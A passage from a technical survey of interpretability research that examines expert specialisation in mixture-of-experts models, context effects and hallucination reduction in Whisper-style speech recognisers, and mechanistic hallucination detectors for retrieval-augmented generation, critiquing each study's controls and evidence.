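An expert could have one neuron for preprocessor directives and another for spices. Each neuron would respond to only one topic, and each output feature would come from one expert, but the router would select that expert for two unrelated reasons. If the code neuron produced larger outputs, a label based on the passages with the strongest outputs would mention only code. Every finding in the table could hold for this expert. Lasy and colleagues make part of this point, noting that an expert may represent its features cleanly even when the routing decision is mixed.

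The results of Zhuo and colleagues and of Lasy and colleagues also concern opposite directions of the relationship between features and experts. Even if each feature comes from one expert, a million features divided among 128 experts is thousands per expert on average, and the features handled by one expert may not be related to each other.

Herbst and colleagues describe an expert as doing one task, while Lasy and colleagues describe it as doing several unrelated ones. Zhuo and colleagues' labels support both descriptions, for different experts. The Java expert fits the first, while the experts for "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" fit the second. At least ten of the 128 labels join themes with no obvious link. The true number of such experts may be higher, because the labelling model was limited to nine words and told to drop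 minor themes.

Asking what share of experts are coherent would be more useful than asking whether experts specialise. In the four experts that Zhuo and colleagues measured, 59% to 87% of features fit the expert's main theme. Applying the same test to all 128 would show how coherence varies across experts. Results may also differ between models, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b and so has less need to combine topics in a single expert. The most direct way to compare the measures of Lasy and colleagues with those of Zhuo and colleagues would be to apply both to the same layer of the same model, which nobody has done yet.

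### Tracing facts to an expert

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a single expert's contribution affects a model's factual answers, which none of the studies above shows. They extended the causal tracing that earlier work applied to transformers and Mamba. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much the model preferred "Virginia" to a false answer, "Milan". They weakened this preference by adding noise to the subject's tokens, then restored either a whole layer's expert output at the last token or one expert's part of it.

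Their procedure deals with the best-of-many problem. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, considering only experts active for at least half of those facts. They then measured the effect on 128 other facts and compared the chosen expert with other active experts in the same layer.

| Model | Effect of restoring the layer | Effect of restoring the chosen expert | Advantage over other active experts |
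|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | 0.901 | 0.463 | 0.400 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 | 0.457 | 0.099 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. Restoring its contribution from a different fact did not help (−0.032), so the expert supplies information about the particular fact. But restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but restoring the pair of experts the router had selected worked better than restoring other pairs, by 0.303 on average.

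This result may be surprising, because Qwen3 sends each token to eight experts and Mixtral sends each to only two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's smaller, more numerous experts may have narrower roles. They note that the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and the facts tested, so the comparison can't establish this.

They also state that they had no dense baseline, so the Qwen3 result may not be specific to mixture-of-experts models. In a dense layer, a small group of neurons might also account for half of the effect. Testing this would require using half of the facts to choose a group of the same size in a dense model, then testing that group on the other half. Without that comparison, the study shows that a single expert can matter for recalling facts, but not that dividing a layer into experts makes facts more localised.

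### Units other than the single expert

The Mixtral result suggests that an expert may be the wrong unit of analysis for some purposes. A router that picks 4 of 32 experts can form 35,960 combinations, and one that picks 8 of 128 can form more than a trillion, so combinations could have much narrower roles than single experts. Another possible unit is the path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through across layers. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports paths that mostly handle punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech, both in its own design, which encourages consistent paths, and under ordinary routing. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) also contrasts experts that have several roles with paths that have one.

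Other evidence suggests that the specialised units are smaller than an expert. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced a handful of predictions through mixture-of-experts models and found hints that features correspond to combinations of a few neurons within one expert. It also examined Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each layer of that model has 128 routed experts and a shared expert that processes every token. In most layers, the routed experts together accounted for at most about half of the measured influence on the prediction. If that is typical of models with shared experts, labelling only the routed experts would leave out much of what such layers do.

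The selection problem is worse for paths and combinations of experts because there are so many of them. If researchers divide tokens into enough groups, most groups will look specialised because each contains only a few similar tokens. The router chooses experts based on a token's hidden state, so a fair test would compare paths with equally small clusters of hidden states. Paths would be a useful unit if they predicted what the model does with a token better than those clusters did.

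## Speech recognition models: where context overrides sound

Speech recognisers, which turn sound into text, differ in how much knowledge of language they use. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) describes three generations now in use. The first maps audio directly to characters without a language model. The second, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, has an encoder and a decoder, and learns an implicit language model from the transcripts in its training data. The third passes the encoder's output to a language model already trained on text. Researchers commonly assume that in encoder-decoder recognisers, the encoder represents the sound and the decoder uses context to choose plausible words.

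In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption. They applied probes, the logit lens and activation patching to Whisper-large-v3 and to Qwen2-Audio, a third-generation model, and concluded that context already biases the encoder towards expected words. This finding was surprising, but many of their other results could have been expected.

### Adapting the methods to audio

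Whisper-large-v3 has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. Each decoder layer uses self-attention to draw on the text so far and cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output. Qwen2-Audio instead places the encoder's output in front of the language model's prompt and has no cross-attention.

The methods needed three changes. An encoder produces a vector for each short slice of audio, called a frame, rather than for each word. For encoder probes, Glazer and colleagues averaged these vectors over the whole recording. Averaging suits properties that stay constant, such as who is speaking, but it discards the order of the sounds.

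For patching, they used white noise as the reference input. If $a_C$ is the activation of component $C$, the patched value is

$$\tilde a_C = (1-\alpha)\,a_C^{\text{speech}} + \alpha\,a_C^{\text{noise}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike a patch from another prompt, a patch from white noise mainly disrupts the component, so it is closer to the removal experiments on hybrid models than to the transplants.

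The third change, the Encoder Lens, skips the encoder's upper layers. It takes the output of an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes the result to the decoder to transcribe.

Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of Whisper's. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says only that the encoder was initialised from Whisper-large-v3, and it lists the weights as trainable, so they may have changed since. Either way, the two encoders are not independent, and agreement between them counts for little more than one observation. Qwen3-Omni would be a better second test because its developers trained its audio encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025).

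### Results that were likely in advance

At the best layer, probes on Whisper's encoder were 94.6% accurate at identifying the speaker's gender, 90.0% at separating clean from difficult recordings, and 97.0% at distinguishing four accents. The accent figure, which comes from layer 22, is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives 79.0% for layer 20 and 82.5% for layer 25, and lists nothing higher.

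These results reveal little about how Whisper works. Gender and accent change the sound itself, and earlier studies had already found speaker identity, emotion and noise in Whisper's encoder. A probe would probably succeed whether or not speech and text models have anything else in common. Glazer and colleagues also point out that Qwen2-Audio identified gender with only 87.8% accuracy when asked directly, and infer that the model encodes more information than its answers reflect. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, and they don't mention including any in the prompt.

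The logit lens gave similarly unsurprising results. In both models, the probability of the token the model eventually chose stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose steeply. As with the tuned lens on Mamba, this shows that the method transfers to a new architecture, but not that earlier findings do.

Some probes may be useful as tools. One probe used the decoder's activation at the end of the transcript to tell perfect transcripts from bad ones. It was right 93.4% of the time for Whisper on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio. Glazer and colleagues describe this as predicting hallucinations, meaning fluent text unrelated to the audio. However, the bad transcripts were the 200 worst from a set of clean recordings on which Whisper gets only about 2% of words wrong, so many probably contain ordinary mistakes. The test also left out middling transcripts,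 which a monitor in real use would have to judge.

### "White lice" and "white rice"

To create conflicts between sound and context, Glazer and colleagues wrote 700 sentences in which one word is unexpected but sounds like a more likely word, and had a text-to-speech program read them aloud. In one example, the voice says "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251.

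They then disrupted components of the encoder and decoder with white noise and counted how many of these errors disappeared. The last row below is not in the paper. It follows from the other rows if the second row counts every error corrected by disrupting the encoder or the decoder.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that followed context | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by disrupting the encoder or the decoder | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
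| Corrected through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |
| Correctable through either one | 120 | 142 |

Damaging the encoder made transcripts more faithful to the sound, which Glazer and colleagues had not expected. They take this as direct evidence that semantic influence originates in the encoder.

The evidence for bias in the encoder is weaker than that. Disrupting the decoder worked nearly as well, and only 10 of Whisper's 153 errors were correctable through the encoder alone. The decoder also gets all its information about the sound from the encoder. Suppose the encoder's output slightly favours "lice", but the decoder's bias toward common phrases favours "rice" a little more strongly. Changing the encoder's output could then change the transcription to "lice", even though all of the bias is in the decoder.

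The number of components tested also matters. An error seems to count toward the encoder's total if disrupting at least one of its components corrected the word. Whisper's encoder has 64 attention and feed-forward components. If each had a 3% chance of correcting a given error, independently of the rest, at least one would succeed 86% of the time. A useful control would apply the same disruptions to the 547 sentences that Whisper got right. If noise turned correct words into wrong ones just as often, the corrections would show only that the right and wrong words had nearly equal scores.

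*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study that patched audio-language models to investigate prosody (the melody and stress of speech), includes controls of this kind. Patching the first layer had almost no effect, so the main result was not simply an effect of replacing activations. Patching every position at once could change the output, but not consistently in the expected direction.

One could test the encoder claim more directly by splicing the same recording of "lice" into a sentence about dinner and a neutral sentence, then replacing the encoder's output for that word in the dinner sentence with its output from the neutral one. The decoder should then write "lice" if the bias arises in the encoder, but still write "rice" if the bias arises in the decoder.

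Qwen2-Audio made 98 more errors than Whisper, although its encoder began as a copy of Whisper's. This suggests that the decoder matters a good deal, since the most obvious difference between the models is that Qwen2-Audio uses a larger language model as its decoder. Further training of the encoder could also have contributed.

### How surprising context in an encoder would be

Glazer and colleagues also probed the encoder for meaning. Using synthetic speech of words from categories such as fruits, countries and clothing, they trained probes to tell pairs of categories apart. Average accuracy peaked at 85.6% in the last encoder layer, and some pairs reached 96.7% or more.

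Word categories can also differ in sound. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions end in "-er". Endings can't be the whole explanation, because academic subjects, which often end in "-ology" or "-ics", averaged only 73.0%. Training the probes on English words and testing them on translations that sound different would be a stronger test of meaning. Even a successful test would show only that the encoder distinguishes kinds of word, not that one word changes how the encoder represents the next.

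Self-attention lets an encoder combine information from the whole recording, so some influence of context was to be expected. Wav2Vec2, a speech model without a text decoder, shows this influence even on individual sounds. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) tested the model on sounds ranging from "l" to "r". English words can start with "tr-" but not "tl-", and the model switched to favoring "r" earlier in the range after "t" than after "s". This effect emerged around the fourth transformer layer.

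Influence from a sentence's meaning is less expected. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) found that Wav2Vec2 mostly followed the sound even when the sentence's meaning favoured another word. If meaning does override sound in Whisper's encoder, that would be a difference from Wav2Vec2 and new knowledge about speech models, but the white-noise experiment doesn't yet establish that it does.

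Researchers can also use word frequency to look for stored expectations. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, trained probes to recognise "up" as a preposition and applied them to phrases such as "pick up". In text models, the more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the ordinary preposition. They also report effects of frequency and predictability in Whisper-small. Because Whisper learns from speech, applying the method to it tests whether a finding transfers between modalities. However, speakers often shorten words in common phrases, so a difference in the encoder may come from the pronunciation rather than from learned expectations.

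Context can also override sound when it arrives as text. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five audio-language models recordings with false written descriptions, such as a continuous alarm with the statement that the sound is not constant. In 64.1% of these cases, a model favoured the right answer without the description and the wrong one with it. They then patched activations from the run without the description into the run with it. Patching the last position before the answer restored the right answer in 81% of the cases they tested, while patching the audio positions restored it in none.

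The second figure was inevitable if the audio came before the description, as it does in their example. A model that reads left to right would then have the same audio activations in both runs, so replacing them would change nothing. The description also never enters the audio encoder, so any bias it causes must arise in the language model. Gao and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out that spoken context biases the encoder.

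### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes repeats itself without stopping. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, the transcript may contain it hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings prone to this. In each decoder layer, they replaced the output of the self-attention, cross-attention or feed-forward part with activations from clean speech, or set it to zero.

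Only cross-attention affected the repetition loops. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of them, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Within layer 18, patching a single head, number 13 of 20, reduced repetition by 78.1%. It was far from certain in advance that the effect would be so concentrated. Decoder-only language models have no cross-attention, so this finding is specific to encoder-decoder models. It can't be checked in Qwen2-Audio, which also lacks cross-attention.

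The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the same recordings were used to find the components and to measure their effect. Choosing the head on half of the recordings and testing it on the rest, as Lu and colleagues did with experts, would correct for this. Glazer and colleagues suggest that a loop starts when cross-attention stops tracking the audio, because its output in layer 18 declined during a repetitive sequence. If so, activations from clean speech might help, but setting cross-attention to zero should not. Separate results for the two interventions would test this explanation.

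Other components seem to be responsible for text that Whisper invents when there is no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) masked each of the 20 self-attention heads in Whisper-large-v3's decoder while the model processed street noise and similar sounds. Hallucinations became less common when any of eight heads was masked, most of all head 1, and more common when any of the other twelve was. The two studies can both be right, because repeating text when given speech and inventing it when given noise are different failures.

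### Decoding unfinished encoder layers

When Glazer and colleagues applied the Encoder Lens to Whisper, most layers up to 22 produced nothing or stray punctuation. Some layers from 20 to 27 produced fluent sentences that began like the recording and then departed from it. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layers 27 to 30 the output often looped, and only the last two layers produced proper transcripts.

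In Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. The sentence probably comes from a dataset of acted emotional speech, and Glazer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model memorised it.

Because the two encoders are so closely related, most of this difference probably comes from the decoders. Neither decoder was trained on intermediate encoder layers, so the lens partly shows what each one produces from unfamiliar input. This makes it better evidence about how the decoder behaves than about what an encoder layer represents. A learned correction for each layer, like the one in the tuned lens, would reduce the problem.

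In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper's encoder to recognise four emotions, then applied the final classifier to intermediate layers. The intermediate predictions began to agree sharply with the final ones only around layer 27. This result describes how fine-tuning changed one model and doesn't test a claim about other networks.

### Features in two audio encoders

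*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. HuBERT-base has only an encoder and learned from the 960 hours of English speech in LibriSpeech by predicting masked stretches of audio. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of multilingual audio with transcripts. Each SAE had 6,144 features. Two features counted as a match if they were active on largely the same inputs.

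| HuBERT features that have a match in | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second SAE trained on the same layer | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| An SAE trained on Whisper | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

According to the paper's summary, more than half of the features are stable across seeds, but among the layers shown here, this is true only of the last two. The seeds are the SAE's, so the first row tests the SAE rather than the network.

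The second row is relevant to universality because almost none of the features match. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Pythia's features matched Mamba's nearly as well as they matched those of another Pythia model. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues suggest that differences in training data and objective caused the mismatch. The architectures also differ, and without a seed variant of either model, we can't tell how much of the mismatch each difference explains. The result does show that two good speech encoders need not share SAE features.

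They may still share information at a coarser level. SAE features in the last layer correctly identified the current phoneme, or speech sound, for 92% of frames in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT. This was an easy test because a frame counted as correct if any active feature had the right label, and the SAEs keep about 50 features active at a time.

*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives another indication that training affects how features carry information. It studied four codecs, networks that compress sound into short codes. Accent information lay mostly in how strongly SAE features were active in the two codecs designed mainly to preserve sound, but mostly in which features were active in the two that had also learned to imitate speech encoders.

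Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues also compared SAE features with electrical brain activity (EEG) from 19 people listening to audiobooks. Some features correlated significantly with the signal at the one electrode they analysed, and many of those features responded to particular vowels. The researchers interpret this as alignment with human processing. A correlation was already likely, though, because vowels are prominent in the sound and the brain responds to sound. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) found that all of Whisper's layers predict recordings made directly from the brain. Showing that the SAE features add something would require comparing them with simple measures such as loudness, and with features from an untrained encoder.

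### Reducing invented transcripts

The clearest practical use of these ports is to stop Whisper from producing text when nobody is speaking. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues steered 100 SAE features and cut false speech detections on three collections of non-speech audio from 37% to 11%. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

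An overlapping group studied the problem in more depth in June 2026. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, trained a classifier to predict from the encoder which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's own filters. They then changed the SAE features $z$ that the classifier relied on most:

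$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar z,$$

where $s$ is −1 for features associated with hallucination, +1 for features associated with its absence and 0 for the rest, and $\bar z$ holds each feature's average strength. With 25 features, this lowered the hallucination rate of Whisper-small from 72.63% to 14.11%. With 10 features in each of two layers, it lowered the rate of Whisper-large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%.

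They infer that hallucination is not only a decoder problem, because the encoder already contains signs of it. Some sign had to be there, since the decoder's output depends on the clip only through the encoder. Their new finding is that a linear classifier can detect these signs fairly well from a small number of features.

Steering's effect on accuracy depends on the language. Whisper-large-v3's word error rate on clean English rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, but its character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, an increase that testing only on English would have missed. Aparin, Popov and colleagues suggest that this happened because the SAEs were not trained on Chinese. But inserting the SAEs without steering gave an average error rate of only 19.09%, so most of the increase seems to come from the steering.

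*AURA* (2026) trains edits to the model's activations without first identifying which heads cause hallucinations. It also reproduces the method of *Calm-Whisper*, which fine-tunes the worst heads. The table compares results for Whisper-large-v3 on a collection of city sounds. The figures come from two papers that define hallucination differently, so small gaps between one paper's rows and the other's mean little.

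| Method | Source of figures | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper | Aparin, Popov and colleagues | 95.98% | 2.11% | 4.02% |
| SAE steering, last encoder layer | Aparin, Popov and colleagues | 30.68% | 2.38% | 4.87% |
| SAE steering, two encoder layers | Aparin, Popov and colleagues | 19.88% | 3.70% | 7.58% |
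| Decoder heads masked | Aparin, Popov and colleagues | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Unmodified Whisper | *AURA* | 89.18% | 1.91% | 3.57% |
| Three decoder heads fine-tuned | *AURA* | 2.10% | 2.10% | 3.65% |
| Trained edits, 5 rounds of training | *AURA* | 4.39% | 2.05% | 3.59% |

The methods that involve training work best, but steering needs no change to Whisper's weights. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) proposes editing the decoder only when Whisper's estimated probability that nobody is speaking exceeds a threshold, which limits the damage to transcripts of real speech. This would miss some hallucinations because, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues note, the estimate is often low for clips that cause them.

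Fine-tuning three heads works about as well as *AURA*'s trained edits, so locating the heads gave engineers a workable target. If fine-tuning three randomly chosen heads worked equally well, the method would still be useful, but its success would not be evidence that the located heads cause hallucinations.

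## Retrieval-augmented generation: copied text against stored knowledge

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model that writes the answer is usually an ordinary transformer with documents from a search system in its prompt, so applying an interpretability method to this setting changes the model's task but not its architecture. Earlier studies of transformers, mostly on short prompts, concluded that some attention heads copy text from the prompt and that feed-forward layers store facts. Researchers can test whether these roles hold when the answer could come from either a document or the model's stored knowledge. Such tests can't provide evidence that the roles hold across architectures, because a role found in Llama with and without documents could still be missing from Mamba.

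### Recall when the answer is in the prompt

In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) ran causal tracing on two transformers, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, using 1,209 factual prompts with and without a retrieved document. GPT-4 wrote the documents, which contained the answers. Restoring the subject's last token had a large effect when there was no document, as in earlier work, but almost none when there was one.

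| Measure | Llama-2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the document reduced the effect of restoring the subject's last token | About 10 | About 35 |
| Fall in the answer's probability after cutting attention from the prompt's last token to the subject, without a document | 20% | 25% |
| The same fall with a document | Under 5% | Under 5% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut", copying the answer from the document and hardly using stored knowledge.

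The factors of 10 and 35 probably overstate the change. Causal tracing can restore only the probability lost by damaging the subject's tokens. Suppose the damage lowers the answer's probability from 60% to 5% without a document, but only from 95% to 90% with one, because the answer is still in the prompt. With the document, no activation can restore more than 5 points. Reporting the restored probability as a share of the probability lost would correct for this.

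Cutting attention avoids that problem and shows that the models no longer need information from the subject. But they may still retrieve the stored fact, since a model with two sources for the same answer can lose one and still answer correctly. Documents that state a false answer would show which source determines the model's answer. Ghosh and colleagues also plan to repeat the work with larger models and a real search system.

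### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a model answers incorrectly despite having accurate documents. They call a response a hallucination if it contradicts the documents or isn't supported by them. They argue that hallucinations occur when the model fails to use what its copying heads retrieve and its later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge.

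Both roles come from work published in 2021. Elhage and colleagues described copying heads, which make the model more likely to output a token they attend to. Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as memories that detect a pattern and output the information associated with it. ReDeEP assumes these descriptions are correct and bases a score on each.

The external context score is meant to measure how much a head uses the documents. For response token $n$ and head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the method takes the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and averages their final-layer vectors to get $e$. It then compares $e$ with the response token's own final-layer vector $x_n^L$:

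$$E_n^{\ell,h} = \cos(e,\, x_n^L).$$

The parametric knowledge score is meant to measure how much a feed-forward layer adds from memory. The method applies the logit lens just before and just after the layer and measures how far the prediction moved:

$$P_n^\ell = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}),\, q(x_n^\ell)\big).$$

Here $q$ converts a vector into next-token probabilities, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The hallucination score for a token adds up the second score over a chosen set of layers $F$ and subtracts the first, added up over a chosen set of heads $A$:

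$$H_n = \alpha\sum_{\ell\in F} P_n^\ell \;-\; \beta\sum_{(\ell,h)\in A} E_n^{\ell,h}.$$

The score for a response is the average over its tokens.

In Llama-2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Because nearly every head shows this difference, it is weak evidence that copying heads play a special role. Heads that copy more tended to show a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.41. But every head's score compares the same response vector with some average of document vectors, so a response that resembles the document will tend to score higher on any head.

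Sun and colleagues also checked where the heads were attending when the model hallucinated. In 77.5% of cases, according to GPT-4o, it was the right passage. They infer that the model usually loses the information afterwards, so a low context score seldom means that a head attended to the wrong passage.

### Interventions on heads and feed-forward layers

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, and separately multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. Disrupting the selected components reduced the likelihood of truthful responses clearly more than disrupting the controls did.

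The matched controls rule out the explanation that any disruption at that depth has the same effect. But the experiment measured only how much less likely the truthful text became, which can happen without the model switching to a memorised answer. A tenfold increase in a layer's output is also far outside its normal range. A more direct test would check whether the model then produced the answer it gives without documents.

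They also tried the opposite change to reduce hallucinations. When a token's hallucination score passed a threshold, they amplified the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers, multiplying them by 5 and 0.2 respectively on one dataset. They had GPT-4o compare the new answers with the originals, and its ratings showed somewhat fewer hallucinations. Amplifying other heads by the same amount would show whether the choice of heads mattered.

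### Detection results

ReDeEP has one version that scores single tokens, as above, and another that scores passages. In the passage version, attention only selects a passage of the document, and a separate embedding model measures how similar that passage is to the response. The table gives the passage version's AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. RAGTruth and Dolly are collections of responses that human annotators labelled.

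| Model and dataset | Best earlier method | ReDeEP | Context score only | Knowledge score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.710 | 0.618 |
| Llama-2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.661 |
| Llama-3 8B, RAGTruth | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.692 | 0.608 |
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 0.711 | 0.795 | 0.755 | 0.638 |
| Llama-2 13B, Dolly | 0.721 | 0.842 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
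| Llama-3 8B, Dolly | 0.704 | 0.735 | 0.617 | 0.733 |

ReDeEP beat every earlier method in the comparison, though by only about 0.02 on RAGTruth. The context score contributes most in the first five rows and almost nothing in the last.

The selected components also vary widely between datasets. For Llama-3 8B, the token version used one head and one feed-forward layer on Dolly, but three heads and 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth. If a fixed set of later layers were responsible for injecting stored knowledge, the best choice should not change this much.

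### Whether detection confirms the mechanism

A detector can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. If hallucinated responses resemble the documents less, for whatever reason, their context scores would still be lower and ReDeEP would still detect some of them. Success is therefore likely whether or not copying heads and feed-forward layers compete as proposed, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

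Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an even simpler explanation for much of the RAGTruth result. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its news summaries. A rule that labels every business description a hallucination and everything else truthful scores 0.712, compared with 0.733 for the token version of ReDeEP.

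Within each task, ReDeEP did much worse. The next table compares it with a linear probe on the same model's activations.

| Task (Llama-2 7B) | ReDeEP, token version | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Answering questions | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summarising news | 0.577 | 0.638 |

The probe's figures come from its best layer, so they somewhat overstate its performance. The 0.395 is also noisy, because few of the business descriptions are truthful. In this model, ReDeEP's mechanism did not predict which business descriptions contain errors. It should have, even if models rely more on memory when describing a business and the difference between tasks is therefore part of the effect.

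ReDeEP also transferred poorly between datasets. It scored 0.62 on Dolly with settings chosen on Dolly, but only 0.50, no better than guessing, with settings chosen on RAGTruth. The linear probes also fell to near chance on new data, so poor transfer isn't specific to ReDeEP.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) raise a more basic objection in *LUMINA*, that Sun and colleagues never checked whether their scores measure the use of documents and memory. This can be checked without hallucination labels, because a context score should be higher when the model has documents than when it has none, and a memory score should be lower. Yeh and colleagues' own scores passed both tests in four models. They don't report the same tests for ReDeEP's scores, though that would be an easy positive control.

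They also ran ReDeEP as a detector on Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family. On RAGTruth it scored 0.762, against 0.761 for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. On a second dataset, HalluRAG, the uncertainty measure scored higher than ReDeEP on all three models tested, with 0.910 against 0.677 on Llama-2 7B.

### ReDeEP's scores in newer models

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed ReDeEP's two scores in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about company finances. Both scores correlated with hallucination in the expected direction, so the method transferred to Qwen. But the finding about copying heads did not transfer, because the heads' context scores no longer correlated with how strongly the heads copy. In ReDeEP, that correlation had linked the first score to its premise. The missing correlation could also be a measurement error, since Tan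 and colleagues measured copying with an approximation that takes less compute.

They then ran Qwen on answers that GPT-4.1-mini had written and used Qwen's scores to detect the errors. This worked about as well as on Qwen's own answers, with an F1 of 75.4% compared with 74.7%. Qwen's heads and layers played no part in producing GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes, so the scores must reflect something about the text and the document that a second model can detect. This makes ReDeEP's approach more useful, since it can check models whose internals are private. It also means that the scores can detect errors without measuring the mechanism that caused them.

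*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower failure, in which a model cites a document that doesn't support its claim. ReDeEP's scores were only 0.54 to 0.67 on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the model and classifier. Dassen and colleagues consider the logit lens unreliable and replaced the knowledge score with the length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds. This vector was longer for correct citations in both models, whereas ReDeEP associates strong feed-forward activity with hallucination.

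This isn't a direct contradiction, because the measure is different and applies to the single digit that identifies a source. Choosing between "1" and "2" requires no stored fact, so strong feed-forward activity at that token may have little to do with memory. The result does show that one can't always treat feed-forward activity as a sign of stored knowledge.

Dassen and colleagues also report that the pattern changes with model size. In the 3B model, attention and feed-forward updates pointed in more similar directions when the citation was correct. In the 8B model, the features chosen for one of three classifiers showed the opposite pattern, while those chosen for the other two matched the 3B model. With two models and about 100 incorrect citations from each, this is weak evidence of a change with scale.

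### Heads that suppress copying

ReDeEP links attention to the use of retrieved documents and feed-forward layers to the use of stored knowledge. Some attention heads don't fit this division, because they make a model less likely to repeat its prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three earlier studies of such heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then asks what Australia's official language is. The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English".

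An earlier study had identified two heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word in the prompt by ten, true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. The heads could be detecting falsehoods or suppressing copying of any kind, so Campregher and colleagues repeated the test with a true statement in the prompt. The same intervention then reduced GPT-2's accuracy to less than 70%. The heads therefore suppress copying of true statements as well as false ones.

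Even the true answers were often copied from the prompt. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the right answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about which company makes the Honda Civic. When the heads were strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts and 23% of the time on the rest. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which seems to recall more facts.

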